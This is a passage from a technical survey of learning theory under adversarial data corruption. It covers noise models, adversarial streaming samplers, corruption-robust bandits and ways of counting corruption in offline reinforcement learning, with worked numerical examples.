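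If the learner must work for every input distribution, the models are equivalent, in that any class that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same noise rate. The error grows somewhat, for example from 0.10 under 5 per cent malicious noise to about 0.15 under 5 per cent nasty noise. The proof treats the removal of examples as a change in the input distribution, which such a learner can handle by assumption. It then uses Blanc and Valiant's theorem to account for the adversary's extra knowledge.

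If the learner only has to work for one fixed distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can efficiently tolerate can be arbitrarily large. This result relies on a basic assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions). For any factor r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise at some rate ε, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty noise at rate ε/r.

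In the construction, some of the labels form a codeword from which the learner can derive a secret key, and the other labels look random without that key. The malicious adversary can add a second copy of an example with the opposite label. The learner then knows that this bit of the codeword is unreliable, and the code can tolerate many such bits. The nasty adversary can replace the example, which leaves no contradiction. Since the codewords contain few 1s, it can change every 1 to 0 within its budget, so the learner gets no information about the key.

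The learner in this construction gains its advantage by detecting contradictory examples, meaning the same input appearing with both labels. Suppose instead that a learner ignores contradictions, so that adding such a pair never changes its output. If it withstands malicious noise at rate ε, then some efficient learner withstands nasty noise at any fixed rate below ε/2, because a malicious adversary can mimic one nasty replacement with two corruptions, one to cancel the original example and one to insert the new one. Under the same cryptographic assumption, this factor of two is the best possible.

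Blanc, Huang and colleagues also show that a common way to make learning more reliable can fail under nasty noise. The method splits the data, trains on several parts and uses the last part to choose the best result. The adversary can coordinate its changes across all the parts, so the held-out part is no longer independent evidence. They give a more careful procedure that works.

### Streams that react to the sampler

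So far, the clean records have not depended on what the learner does. In the streaming setting, the adversary submits one item per round, the sampler decides whether to keep it, and the adversary sees that decision before choosing the next item. The sample is meant to represent the stream. No item is false, because the stream is whatever the adversary submits.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) give a simple attack in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. The adversary starts with the range from 0 to 1 and always submits the midpoint of its current range. It then moves to the right half of the range if the sampler keeps the item, and to the left half if not.

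| Round | Item | Kept? | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | no | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | no | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | yes | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

The sampler kept 0.25 and 0.28125, the two lowest items. The kept items are always the lowest, because each new item lies above every item already kept and below every item already rejected. If the sampler keeps each of 1,000 items with probability 10 per cent, it ends up with about 100 items, the lowest in the stream. Items up to the highest one kept then make up about 10 per cent of the stream and 100 per cent of the sample, and the sample's median is near the stream's fifth percentile.

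The sampler worked correctly, keeping each item with an independent 10 per cent chance. For any threshold fixed in advance, the sample would still give a good estimate by the martingale argument described earlier, because the chance of keeping the next item, given the past, doesn't depend on its value. The attack works because the misleading threshold takes shape together with the sample. An analyst is therefore fairly safe when asking one question fixed beforehand, but not when searching through all possible thresholds afterwards.

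With finitely many thresholds, a union bound (adding up the failure probabilities) solves the problem. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a reservoir sample, which holds a fixed number k of items and replaces old ones at random, represents R sets to within γ at the end of the stream, with probability at least 1 − β, if

k ≥ 2( ln R + ln(2/β) ) / γ².

For thresholds on 32-bit integers, R is 2³², so an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes a sample of about 5,200 items, whatever the adversary does and however long the stream is. The attack needs very precise numbers because each halving uses another binary digit, so 1,000 rounds in this form take about 1,000 digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev therefore regard the attack as theoretical, which seems right for ordinary stored numbers.

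### Why the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension

If the stream is fixed in advance, a sample of order (v + ln(1/β))/γ² is enough for every set in a family of VC dimension v. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, yet the attack defeats them. VC dimension is the wrong measure here because it is defined on points chosen all at once, whereas the adversary chooses each point after seeing what happened to the last.

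*Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) defines the *Littlestone dimension* of a family of sets using a branching tree of questions. Each question asks whether some point is in the set, and the answer determines the next question. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every sequence of answers fits at least one set in the family.

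For thresholds on the real line, the tree's first question is about 0.5. The second is about 0.75 if the answer was "in" and 0.25 if it was "out", and each later question halves the remaining interval. Every sequence of answers fits some threshold, so the tree can be arbitrarily deep and the dimension is infinite. The attack follows this same tree, with "kept" in place of "in", so at the end some threshold separates the kept items from the rejected ones. On a list of N ordered values, the halving stops after about log₂ N questions, which is why finite precision protects the sampler.

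*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that a bounded sample can represent every set in a family, against any such adversary and for streams of any length, exactly when the family's Littlestone dimension L is finite. An ordinary random sample of size on the order of (L + ln(1/β))/γ² is then enough. Finite Littlestone dimension is also the condition for online classification, where a learner predicts labels one at a time and an adversary picks each example after seeing the earlier predictions.

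A stream can depend on an algorithm's earlier outputs even when no one intends harm. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a network monitor that reroutes traffic based on its own estimates, which changes the traffic it sees next. This feedback breaks the standard proofs' assumption that an algorithm's random choices are independent of the data. One remedy the paper surveys hides those choices using differential privacy, which adds noise to outputs. The subsampling theorem similarly relies on the adversary not knowing the random draw, which happens after the adversary has finished.

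### What fails when corruption changes later data

Blanc and Valiant's theorem assumes that m clean records are drawn independently from one distribution. The adversary then alters this sample, with a budget that measures the changes record by record. The assumption fails if corruption changes later data, because there is then no such clean sample for the adversary to alter.

In the corridor, the analyst has to decide whether the records after the jump back to position 1 count as corrupted. If they do, one change can use up a large part of the adversary's budget, even though the adversary never touched those records. If they count as clean, the clean records no longer come from the same distribution, which the theorem doesn't allow for, and subsampling can't restore moves that the collector never made.

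The same difficulty arises in proofs about streams. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) treats the two kinds of adversary separately. If the adversary is oblivious, the analysis can treat the corrupted items and their times as fixed, so the samples used for an estimate are independent of the later data. Those samples may depend on later items when the adversary reacts to the past, so the proof needs a different argument.

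The theorem can still apply if we treat each whole episode as one record, provided that every episode starts afresh, the collector's policy never changes, and the adversary interferes in only a small fraction of episodes. The clean episodes are then independent draws from one distribution, and an adversary who acts live can do no more than one who edits entire episodes afterwards. However, D becomes the number of possible episodes, which is much larger, and m becomes a number of episodes.

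When the assumption fails, the theorem doesn't determine whether an adversary who reacts during collection is stronger than an oblivious one with the same budget. A different proof might still show that they are equivalent for a given task. The threshold attack doesn't settle the question either, because its adversary writes the entire stream with no budget limiting it, and the sampler is meant to describe that stream rather than a clean distribution behind it. Proving a separation would require a specific task and budget, a method that succeeds against every oblivious adversary, and a proof that no method does as well with the same amount of data when the adversary can react.

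## Deciding what the adversary knows when the learner chooses actions

Bandits are the simplest setting for studying how much an adversary gains by seeing the learner's current action before choosing the corruption, because they have no state for the adversary to damage. For linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of an action's d features, matching upper and lower bounds now determine this gain up to logarithmic factors.

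### The order of moves in a round

The weak adversary comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot keeps triggering an advertisement without clicking on it, so that the site will show a competitor's instead. Each round runs like this:

1. The learner sets a probability for each action.
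2. The environment draws a clean reward for every action.
3. The adversary, who knows those probabilities, the clean rewards and everything from earlier rounds, sets a corrupted reward for every action.
4. The learner draws its action and sees that action's corrupted reward.

The strong adversary moves later, as in the model of Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*:

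1. The learner chooses its action.
2. The environment draws the clean reward.
3. The adversary sees the action and the clean reward, and may change the reward.
4. The learner sees the result.

The weak adversary therefore knows everything except the outcome of the learner's random draw. The names vary between papers. For example, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the adversary studied by Lykouris and colleagues "medium" and uses "weak" for an oblivious one.

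### How a rare action amplifies corruption

Many bandit algorithms update their estimate for every action in every round, although they receive the reward of only one. The usual method is *importance weighting*, which divides the observed reward by the probability of the action drawn and records zero for all the others. Suppose a website shows a headline with probability 0.01, and showing it yields a reward of 0.5. The estimate is 50 when the site shows the headline and 0 otherwise, so its average is the true reward, 0.5.

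The division also multiplies any corruption by 100. Suppose an adversary wants to add 100 to the headline's total estimated reward. A weak adversary has to commit before the draw, so each unit of budget it uses to raise the headline's reward by 1 has only a 1 per cent chance of adding 100 to the estimate. That adds 1 on average, so it needs a budget of about 100. A strong adversary can wait until the site shows the headline, then raise the reward by 1 and add the full 100 using a single unit. Di and Gu identify this as the reason standard estimates break down under strong corruption.

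Algorithms that use more ordinary averages have the same weakness. The method in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) works in epochs and occasionally draws actions that look bad, in case corruption is the reason. If it draws one such action with probability 0.01 in each round of a 10,000-round epoch, it draws that action about 100 times. A weak adversary with a budget of 100 can plan to change the action's reward by 1 in each of 100 rounds, but the learner will see only about one of those changes, so the average moves by about 0.01. A strong adversary with the same budget can change all 100 rewards that the learner sees, which moves the average by 1.

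Gupta and colleagues use a martingale argument in their proof. Given the past, the weak adversary's planned corruption is fixed, but whether the learner draws the action is still random. The corruption that reaches the learner therefore stays close to its expected share. If the adversary sees the draw first, the corruption depends on it, and this step of the proof fails.

Lykouris and colleagues rely on the same protection. They run several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel, with the slower copies more robust to corruption. If the learner consults a slow copy with probability p, that copy receives only about a fraction p of the corruption.

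### One adversary, two ways of counting

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* shows that the difference between the two adversaries can also be described as a difference in how to measure corruption. A strong adversary follows some rule, such as "if the site shows headline B, lower its reward by 1, and otherwise do nothing". It could write this rule down before the draw, with one entry per action, and the draw would decide which entry takes effect. Seeing the action therefore doesn't let the adversary do anything more, but it means that only the entry that takes effect counts as corruption, rather than the whole plan.

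Let εₜ(a) be the change planned for action a in round t, and let aₜ be the action that the learner draws. The two measures are

C = Σₜ |εₜ(aₜ)|  and  C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |εₜ(a)|.

C is the total corruption on the actions the learner chooses, and it corresponds to the strong adversary. C∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest change the adversary plans for any action, whether or not the learner chooses that action, and it corresponds to the weak adversary. If the adversary plans to change one headline's reward by 1 in each of 10,000 rounds, and the site shows that headline 1 per cent of the time, then C is about 100 and C∞ is 10,000.

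The equivalence proof assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the history and the current action. Bogunovic et al. and Di and Gu also let the adversary see the random noise in the reward, so a written plan would need an entry for each combination of action and clean reward.

C is never larger than C∞, so a regret bound in terms of C still holds if one replaces C with C∞, but a bound in terms of C∞ doesn't necessarily hold with C in its place. Anyone checking a robustness claim therefore needs to know which of the two sums "corruption" refers to.

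### Separate arms

The oldest results concern K *arms*, or actions that share no features, so one action's reward gives no information about another's. In this setting, a strong adversary can do about K times as much damage as a weak one with the same budget.

Suppose nine of ten arms always earn 0, the other always earns 1, and the adversary has a budget of 100. A strong adversary sees which arm the learner picks, so it can change the good arm's reward to 0 only when the learner tries that arm, and the learner sees only zeros. In 1,000 rounds, the learner must try some arm at most 100 times. If that is the good arm, the adversary's budget is enough to hide it the whole time, and the learner loses at least 900. A weak adversary facing a learner that picks at random has to lower the good arm's reward in every round, whether or not the learner tries it, and runs out of budget after 100 rounds.

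Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, against a strong adversary with budget C, every algorithm can incur regret of order KC. They also show that a simple elimination algorithm matches this bound, on top of its ordinary regret, if it is given C. For the weak adversary, they give the regret added by corruption as order C∞, with no factor of K.

Earlier bounds were weaker. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues doesn't need the corruption budget C as an input, but its bound multiplies the clean regret by KC, where K is the number of arms. If there are ten arms and nine fall short of the best by 0.1, the clean regret is about Σ 1/Δ = 90, where Δ is an arm's shortfall. (The numbers here leave out constants and logarithms.) A budget of 100 multiplies that by 1,000, giving 90,000. Gupta and colleagues add the two terms instead, so their bound is 1,000 + 90 = 1,090. Their corruption term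 still contains the factor K, and they left open whether it could be removed in general. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* points out that a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards achieves regret of √(KT) + C∞ over T rounds. This bound doesn't multiply the corruption by K, but its clean term is larger when the arms are easy to tell apart.

Comparing these papers takes some care because Lykouris and colleagues compute regret on the corrupted rewards. Bogunovic and colleagues note that this choice changes the regret by at most order C, which is usually no more than the corruption term already in the bound.

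### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, the learner can use the rewards of some actions to predict those of others, so the dimension d takes the place of the number of arms. The best rates for a known budget are

- d√T + dC against a strong adversary, and
- d√T + √d C∞ against a weak one.

The first term, the regret without corruption, is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 when d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. The table lists the corruption terms for a budget of 5,000.

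| Upper bound from | Adversary | Corruption term | Value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Strong | d^(3/2) C | 158,000 | 50,000 |
| He and colleagues | Strong | dC | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* | Weak | √d C∞ | 15,800 | 15,800 |

The lower bound for the strong adversary also comes from Bogunovic and colleagues. It holds even if the learner knows C, and even when the actions are just d separate arms, where the adversary can hide the good arm as described above.

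He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, matched it by uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to records that few similar records support. Their method also works when the available actions change from round to round, as when a news site has new articles every day. The elimination method of Bogunovic and colleagues has to repeat the same actions many times, so it can't handle this case in general. Earlier methods that could handle it had a corruption term of order dC√T, which is 50 million in the example, too large to be informative for a run of a million rounds.

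A budget of 5,000 means something different in each row, so the values 50,000 and 15,800 don't compare two defences against the same attack. The √d C∞ term is smaller only when C∞ is less than √d times C. If the adversary changes the rewards of all actions by the same amount, C and C∞ are equal and the weak bound is better. If it targets an action that the learner draws 1 per cent of the time, a C of 5,000 corresponds to a C∞ of about 500,000, and the weak bound is useless.

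### Where the factors d and √d come from

The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* achieves either rate, depending on which budget it is given. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. At the start of a phase, it computes a probability distribution over the remaining actions that keeps the estimates for all of them reasonably accurate (a *G-optimal design*). It draws every action in the phase from this distribution, fits a regression, and drops the actions whose estimated reward is below the best by more than a margin that accounts for corruption.

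Consider a phase of m rounds. If the adversary changes the reward of the drawn action a by ε, the estimate for another action b moves by wε/m, where

w = bᵀG⁻¹a

and G is the average of aaᵀ under the design. The design guarantees that |w| is never more than d and that the mean of w² is at most d. A strong adversary can wait for draws where |w| is close to d, so it moves the estimate by up to dC/m. A weak adversary pays the same whichever action comes up, so it gets only the average |w|, which is at most √d.

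For separate arms, w equals d with probability 1/d and is otherwise 0. Its average is therefore 1, which is why the damage from the weak adversary has no extra factor. When the actions point in many different directions, |w| can be near √d for almost every draw, and the adversary can choose the sign of each planned change so that all the changes push in the same direction.

### Why the learner has to choose at random

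A deterministic learner can't reduce the corruption term in its regret to √d C∞. An adversary that knows the history can run the same algorithm to predict the next action and plan a change for that action only. The largest planned change in each round is then the one that takes effect, so C∞ equals C and the strong lower bound applies. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* uses this argument to prove that every deterministic algorithm can suffer regret of order d√T + dC∞.

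This affects methods whose descriptions look almost identical. Earlier elimination algorithms specify how often to play each action in a phase but not the order. If an implementation uses a fixed order, its corruption term against a weak adversary with a budget of 5,000 can be 50,000 rather than 15,800. The method of He and colleagues has the same limitation because it always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Drawing actions at random does not help if the adversary can predict the random numbers, for instance because it knows the seed.

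When the available actions change each round, the 2024 paper shows only that the best rate against a weak adversary lies between √d C∞ and dC∞.

### When the learner doesn't know the budget

All the rates for linear bandits above assume that the learner knows the budget or an upper limit on it. This assumption matters little against a weak adversary. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* notes that a general reduction by Wei and colleagues removes the need to know C∞ but adds a logarithmic factor. Not knowing C is a serious problem when the adversary is strong.

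Suppose a site has two headlines, a million rounds, and an algorithm that guarantees regret of at most 1,000 when there is no corruption. In one world, headline A earns 0.5 per showing and headline B earns 0.4. Each showing of B adds 0.1 to the regret, so the algorithm can show B at most 10,000 times. In another world, B earns 0.6, but a strong adversary subtracts 0.2 from the observed reward every time the site shows B. The site sees the same data in both worlds, so it still shows B at most 10,000 times. The adversary's total corruption is at most 2,000, and the site's regret is at least 0.1 × 990,000 = 99,000. A weak adversary would need total corruption of 200,000 to hide B's true reward in every round.

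Bogunovic and colleagues prove a result of this form: if an algorithm guarantees regret R without corruption, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. A learner that performs well on clean data is therefore easier to mislead, because it stops trying the actions that look worse.

A learner that knows the budget C can avoid this by waiting longer before it rules out an action. The elimination algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse widens its margin of error by C/N, where N is the number of times it has tried an action. With C = 2,000, an average over 10,000 showings could be wrong by 0.2. B might therefore really earn 0.6, so the site keeps testing it.

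A learner that doesn't know the corruption budget can guess it. He and colleagues set the assumed budget to √T, which keeps the regret at about d√T if the guess is high enough but gives no guarantee if it is too low. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for separate arms whose regret is about √(KT) + KC². For two arms and a million rounds, this bound becomes useless once C reaches about 700. They also give an algorithm with an expected regret of about √(KC) T^(2/3), whose bound stays useful until C reaches about 5,000. When C is only 1, however, that bound is around 14,000, compared with about 1,400 for the first algorithm. Someone who can't put a limit on the corruption has to decide how much performance on clean data to give up for protection that may not be needed.

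### When the clean rewards change as well

So far, each action's expected reward has been fixed. In an *adversarial* bandit, an adversary can change the clean rewards from round to round, and the learner competes with the best single action over the whole run. An algorithm that handles arbitrary rewards may still need protection against corruption, even though it could treat the corrupted rewards as the real ones.

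With separate arms and a weak adversary, an algorithm that has low regret on the corrupted rewards has at most 2C∞ more regret on the clean ones. This is because switching to the clean rewards changes the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most C∞ each.

Against a strong adversary, doing well on the corrupted rewards does not guarantee doing well on the clean ones, because C limits the changes to the actions that the learner draws, but not the changes planned for the best action. Suppose a site chooses which headline to show, and the adversary lowers the best headline's reward by 0.5 whenever the site shows it. The site soon shows it rarely, so C stays small. But in a table of the rewards that each headline would get if shown, the best headline looks bad in every round. The algorithm does well on this table but badly on the clean rewards, on which it is judged.

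Linear bandits add a second obstacle, which arises even when the adversary is weak. The algorithm relies on rewards being linear in the features, but an adversary can corrupt the reward of one action and leave those of very similar actions alone. Usually no linear function fits the resulting rewards.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* gave the first bounds for this problem that grow linearly with C or C∞. Its bound matches the rate for fixed rewards when the adversary is weak, but rises to √(d³T) + dC when the adversary is strong, which makes the clean term in the running example 31,600 instead of 10,000. In October 2026 Di and Gu closed this gap with a bound of d√T + dC. They report that the AI models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the algorithm's core design and the main proof strategy.

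Di and Gu's algorithm keeps a running total of estimated rewards for every action, and in each round it chooses probabilities that favour high totals without committing too quickly. It newly assigns each action a *radius*, a number that limits how far one unit of corruption can move that action's estimate. In ordinary importance weighting, the shift also depends on how rare the drawn action is, and a strong adversary exploits this. Di and Gu cancel this dependence by dividing by the radius of the drawn action, and they adjust the rest of the formula so the estimates remain correct on average. A corruption of size c then moves the estimate for action i by at most 3c times the radius of i, whichever action the learner draws.

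The radii never shrink, so corruption can move the total for action i by at most 3C times that action's final radius. The algorithm gives each action a bonus proportional to its radius. If the adversary has hidden a good action, the bonus is large enough to make up for the lost reward. The bonuses also lead the learner to choose actions that don't deserve them, and the main work in the proof is to choose the radii so that the reward lost this way is only about dC in total.

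The algorithm needs to know C, and it handles a finite list of actions. For a continuous range of actions, Di and Gu replace it with a fine grid, which preserves the rate but can require about 10⁶³ grid points when d = 10 and T is a million. It is still an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate for general action sets. Even with a short list of actions, each round involves a difficult optimisation problem, and Di and Gu don't have a provably efficient solver for it.

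## Choosing how to count the corruption

In a bandit, the adversary can only change rewards, so its budget is a sum of reward changes, and the only choice is between C and C∞. With states, a budget can count damaged records, count damaged episodes or measure the size of the damage, so the same attack can total 100 by one method and 20,000 by another.

### Records, trajectories, pairs and episodes

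The simplest budget is a fraction ε of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues count single records, or *tuples*, while Tran and colleagues count whole trajectories. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) study learning from preferences, where each item in the dataset is a pair of trajectories and a label showing which one a person preferred. Their adversary inspects the dataset and may alter both the trajectories and the labels in a fraction ε of the items. Liu and colleagues set the budget as a number instead of a fraction, and they also count items that the adversary adds or deletes.

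*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines the corruption budget C as the number of episodes an adversary corrupts while a learner explores. Before each episode, the adversary sees the learner's policy and the past, and decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it may replace all the reward and transition rules.

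It makes sense to choose a unit that matches how the corruption happens. A fraction of tuples suits a database fault that hits individual rows, and a count of episodes suits an attacker who takes over a device for a whole session. Counts like these are also practical because a system's operators can sometimes put an upper bound on them from outside knowledge, such as how many devices an attacker could have reached.

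### Why counting changed records fails during collection

In the corridor example, a single diversion changed three records, so counting changed records would treat it as three corruptions. This overcount grows with the length of the episode. If a patient visits the clinic 20 times and someone swaps the tablets after visit 10, the count can reach 11, because the record of visit 10 and all ten later records may differ.

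The number of records a swap changes also depends on when the swap happens. A swap at visit 1 can change 20 records and a swap at visit 20 only one, so a limit of 1,100 changed records would allow 55 swaps at the first visit or 1,100 at the last.

When outcomes are partly random, the count of changed records isn't well defined. Without the swap, the patient's pressure at visit 12 might have been 140 or 150, and whether the record "changed" depends on which it would have been. The count also can't separate the effects of two swaps in the same episode.

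### The Bellman gap

Ye and colleagues avoid these problems in their offline paper by comparing rules instead of records. Their budget ζ is an upper limit on

Σₕ Σᵢ | (𝔹ₕ g)(sᵢₕ, aᵢₕ) − (𝔹ᵢₕ g)(sᵢₕ, aᵢₕ) |,

where

- i runs over the n episodes, and h over the H steps of each episode;
- sᵢₕ and aᵢₕ are the state the collector was in and the action it took at step h of episode i;
- g assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each possible next state, and may differ from step to step;
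- 𝔹ₕ is the Bellman operator under the true rules;
- 𝔹ᵢₕ is the same operator under the rules as the adversary altered them in episode i.

The formula uses the state the collector reached, even if the adversary sent it there. At any later step that follows the true rules, the two operators agree and the term is zero. The tablet swap therefore adds to the corruption total at visit 10 but not at visits 11 to 20.

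Raising a reward by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the corruption whatever g is, but the amount a diversion adds depends on g. If g assigns 0.8 to the state that should have come next and 0.3 to the one that did, the diversion adds the gap between them, 0.5. The offline definition doesn't specify which g to use. For learners that explore, *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) takes the largest gap over every g with values between 0 and 1. This is the safer reading, but it can count a small diversion as heavily as a large one. Some g assigns 1 to a blood pressure of 140 and 0 to 141, so moving a patient from 140 to 141 can add as much corruption as moving them to 200.

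Wei and colleagues use a coarser version. For each episode t, they take the largest gap over all states, all actions and all g, including states the learner never visits, and multiply it by H. The result, cₜ, is an upper limit on how far the corruption in that episode can shift any policy's expected reward. They then add these up in two ways:

Cᵃ = Σₜ cₜ  and  Cʳ = √(T Σₜ cₜ²),

where T is the number of episodes. The two totals are equal if the corruption is the same in every episode, and Cʳ is larger if a few episodes contain most of it.

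### One attack under each count

For example, a dataset of 10,000 episodes with 20 steps each has 200,000 records. In 100 of the episodes, the adversary diverts the transition at step 10 and does nothing else. All values lie between 0 and 1.

| What is counted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the adversary altered | 100 | 0.05% of records |
| Records that differ from the clean run | up to 1,100 | up to 0.55% of records |
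| Corrupted episodes | 100 | 1% of episodes |
| Corrupted pairs, if the episodes form 5,000 pairs | 50 to 100 | 1% to 2% of pairs |
| Bellman gap ζ | up to 100 | |
| Cᵃ | up to 2,000 | |
| Cʳ | up to 20,000 | |

The second row is 100 × 11, because each diversion can change the records of steps 10 to 20. Each diversion creates a Bellman gap of at most 1, so ζ is at most 100. Wei and colleagues multiply the gap by H, which raises the limit to 20 per corrupted episode. Cᵃ is therefore at most 2,000, and Cʳ is at most √(10,000 × 100 × 20²) = 20,000. In their setting, the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so regret over this run can't exceed 10,000, and a bound that includes a term of 20,000 is uninformative.

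The episode count C also depends on how we describe the adversary, even when the data have the same distribution. Suppose the adversary instead alters the rules of every episode so that the transition at step 10 goes astray with probability 1 per cent. About 100 episodes go astray, as before, and ζ is still at most 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, but C is now 10,000 because the rules of every episode have been altered. The data would have the same distribution if, before each episode, the adversary decided at random, with probability 1 per cent, whether to alter the rules so that the transition was certain to go astray. C would then be about 100. An analyst who can choose between the two descriptions should use the second.

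### What each count leaves out

A count of records or episodes ignores the size of the changes. If the adversary lowers one reward by 0.01 in each of 100 episodes, C is 100 and ζ is 1. If it diverts all 20 transitions in each of those episodes, C is still 100, but ζ can reach 2,000. In Mandal and colleagues' model, flipping one label also uses as much of the budget as rewriting both trajectories.

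Very small changes cause the opposite problem. With ζ = 100, an adversary could shift all 200,000 rewards by 0.0005 each. Every record would then be corrupt, and a guarantee that tolerates a fraction ε of false records would not apply. The Bellman gap handles this case easily, so it also covers *misspecification*, where there is no adversary but the learner's model is slightly wrong everywhere.

In practice ζ is hard to measure, since computing it requires the true rules. Even in simulation, Ye and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the number of altered records by a "corruption scale". In two attacks on the rewards of a simulated running robot, they corrupt the same 20 per cent of records but report ζ of 5.99 million for the first and 599,000 for the second, because the scales are 30 and 3. They warn that the approximation may not hold for rewards. The first attack replaces a reward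 with a random number between −30 and 30, which typically changes it by about 15. The second multiplies the reward by −3, so a reward of 5 changes by 20. For rewards of that size, the second attack changes the reward more, even though its reported ζ is smaller.

For attacks on the next state, the scale is in standard deviations of the state instead of units of reward. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrupted dynamics are harder to handle than corrupted rewards, since performance falls further at a smaller ζ. They may be right, but comparing the ζ values can't show this because they are in different units.

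Neither the fraction of records corrupted nor ζ reflects where the corruption falls. In Zhang and colleagues' worst-case example, the adversary applies all the corruption it is allowed to the state-action pair that appears least often. If only 200 records in the log show the high dose given to severely ill patients, falsifying 100 of them corrupts 0.05 per cent of the log but half the evidence about that dose in those patients.

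ζ also leaves out lost coverage. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 episodes would have reached severely ill patients after step 10, and the adversary diverts exactly those. The log then contains nothing about such patients from the later steps, and ζ is still at most 100. Ye and colleagues account for this loss in a separate coverage coefficient, which multiplies ζ/n in their bound. They define it on the states and actions in the collected log. Someone who instead calculates coverage from how the collector behaves without interference will get a guarantee that is too optimistic.

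### Mistakes to avoid when comparing papers

**Treating every ε as the same quantity.** Tran and colleagues list their own bound beside those of Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, using ε for all of them. In the example above, 1 per cent of trajectories is 100 episodes, or 2,000 records. One per cent of tuples is also 2,000 records, but the adversary can corrupt 20 per cent of the trajectories by putting each record in a different episode. With 5 per cent of tuples, it can corrupt every trajectory. A guarantee for a fraction ε of tuples therefore also covers a fraction ε of trajectories, if its other assumptions hold, whereas a guarantee for a fraction ε of trajectories covers only ε/20 of the tuples.

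Ye and colleagues convert between their budget ζ and a fraction of records ε by setting ε = ζ/(nH). In the example, this gives 100/200,000 = 0.05 per cent, which is correct because each diversion adds the full 1 to ζ. If each added only 0.01, the formula would give 0.0005 per cent, although the adversary would have altered just as many steps.

**Mixing per-step and total budgets.** The offline paper by Ye and colleagues sums the gaps over all steps, while the online paper limits the sum at each step separately. Both budgets are 100 if all 100 diversions happen at step 10. If five happen at each of the 20 steps, the offline budget is still 100 but the online budget is 5.

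This difference also affects how the bounds look. For linear processes with d features, the corruption term is dζ/n in the offline bound on suboptimality and Hdζ in the online bound on regret. The extra H only converts a per-step budget into a total, which is why the online term looks H times worse after dividing the regret by the number of episodes.

**Ignoring the range of the rewards.** Ye and colleagues assume in both papers that a whole episode earns at most 1, while Lykouris and colleagues let each step earn up to 1. With up to 1 per step, the ten steps after a diversion can earn up to 10, so the same 100 diversions would give a ζ of up to 1,000.

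**Comparing scores on corrupted rewards with scores on clean ones.** Lykouris and colleagues define regret using the rules in force in each episode, corrupted or not. They bound it by the regret under the clean rules plus CH, which is 100 × 20 = 2,000 in the example. Wei and colleagues, who use clean rewards, point out that a 2021 bound by Jin, Huang and Luo defines regret differently. For long runs that bound is about G + √(GC), where G measures how hard the clean problem is and C is the total corruption, which in that work affects only rewards. With G = 100 and C = 10,000, this gives 1,100, while a bound of G + C on clean regret gives 10,100. Converting the 2021 bound to clean rewards can add a term of order C, which removes this apparent ninefold advantage, so Wei and colleagues list it as G + C.

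## Proving a guarantee for a dataset corrupted after collection

Zhang and colleagues bound how much reward a learned policy can lose when a fraction ε of the records in its training log is falsified after collection. They also prove that some of this loss remains however large the log is.

The examples below use a process with 10 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, where each step earns up to 1 point. The log has 200,000 records and the adversary replaces 200 of them, so ε = 0.001.

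### What the proof assumes

1. The clean records are independent draws, with state-action pairs from one fixed distribution ν. The true rules are the same at every step.
2. The adversary is sample-adaptive and may replace up to εN of the N records.
3. The process is a *linear Markov decision process*, meaning that it has linear features of dimension d, and the learner knows them. No feature vector is longer than 1. The example is a table with 100 pairs, so d = 100.

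Zhang and colleagues also assume that the learner has a robust regression method, which they treat as a black box. It receives features x and targets y = x·w + noise, with a fraction ε of the examples replaced, and returns an estimate of w. If the noise has size γ, the method has to satisfy two conditions:

- Under uniform coverage ξ, the estimate is within about γε/ξ of w, plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N.
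- Under any coverage, the squared prediction error, averaged over ν, is at most about γ²ε, plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/N.

When rewards are bounded, ordinary least squares already meets both conditions, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

The algorithm, R-LSVI for short, works backwards from the last step:

1. Split the log at random into H batches, one per step.
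2. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
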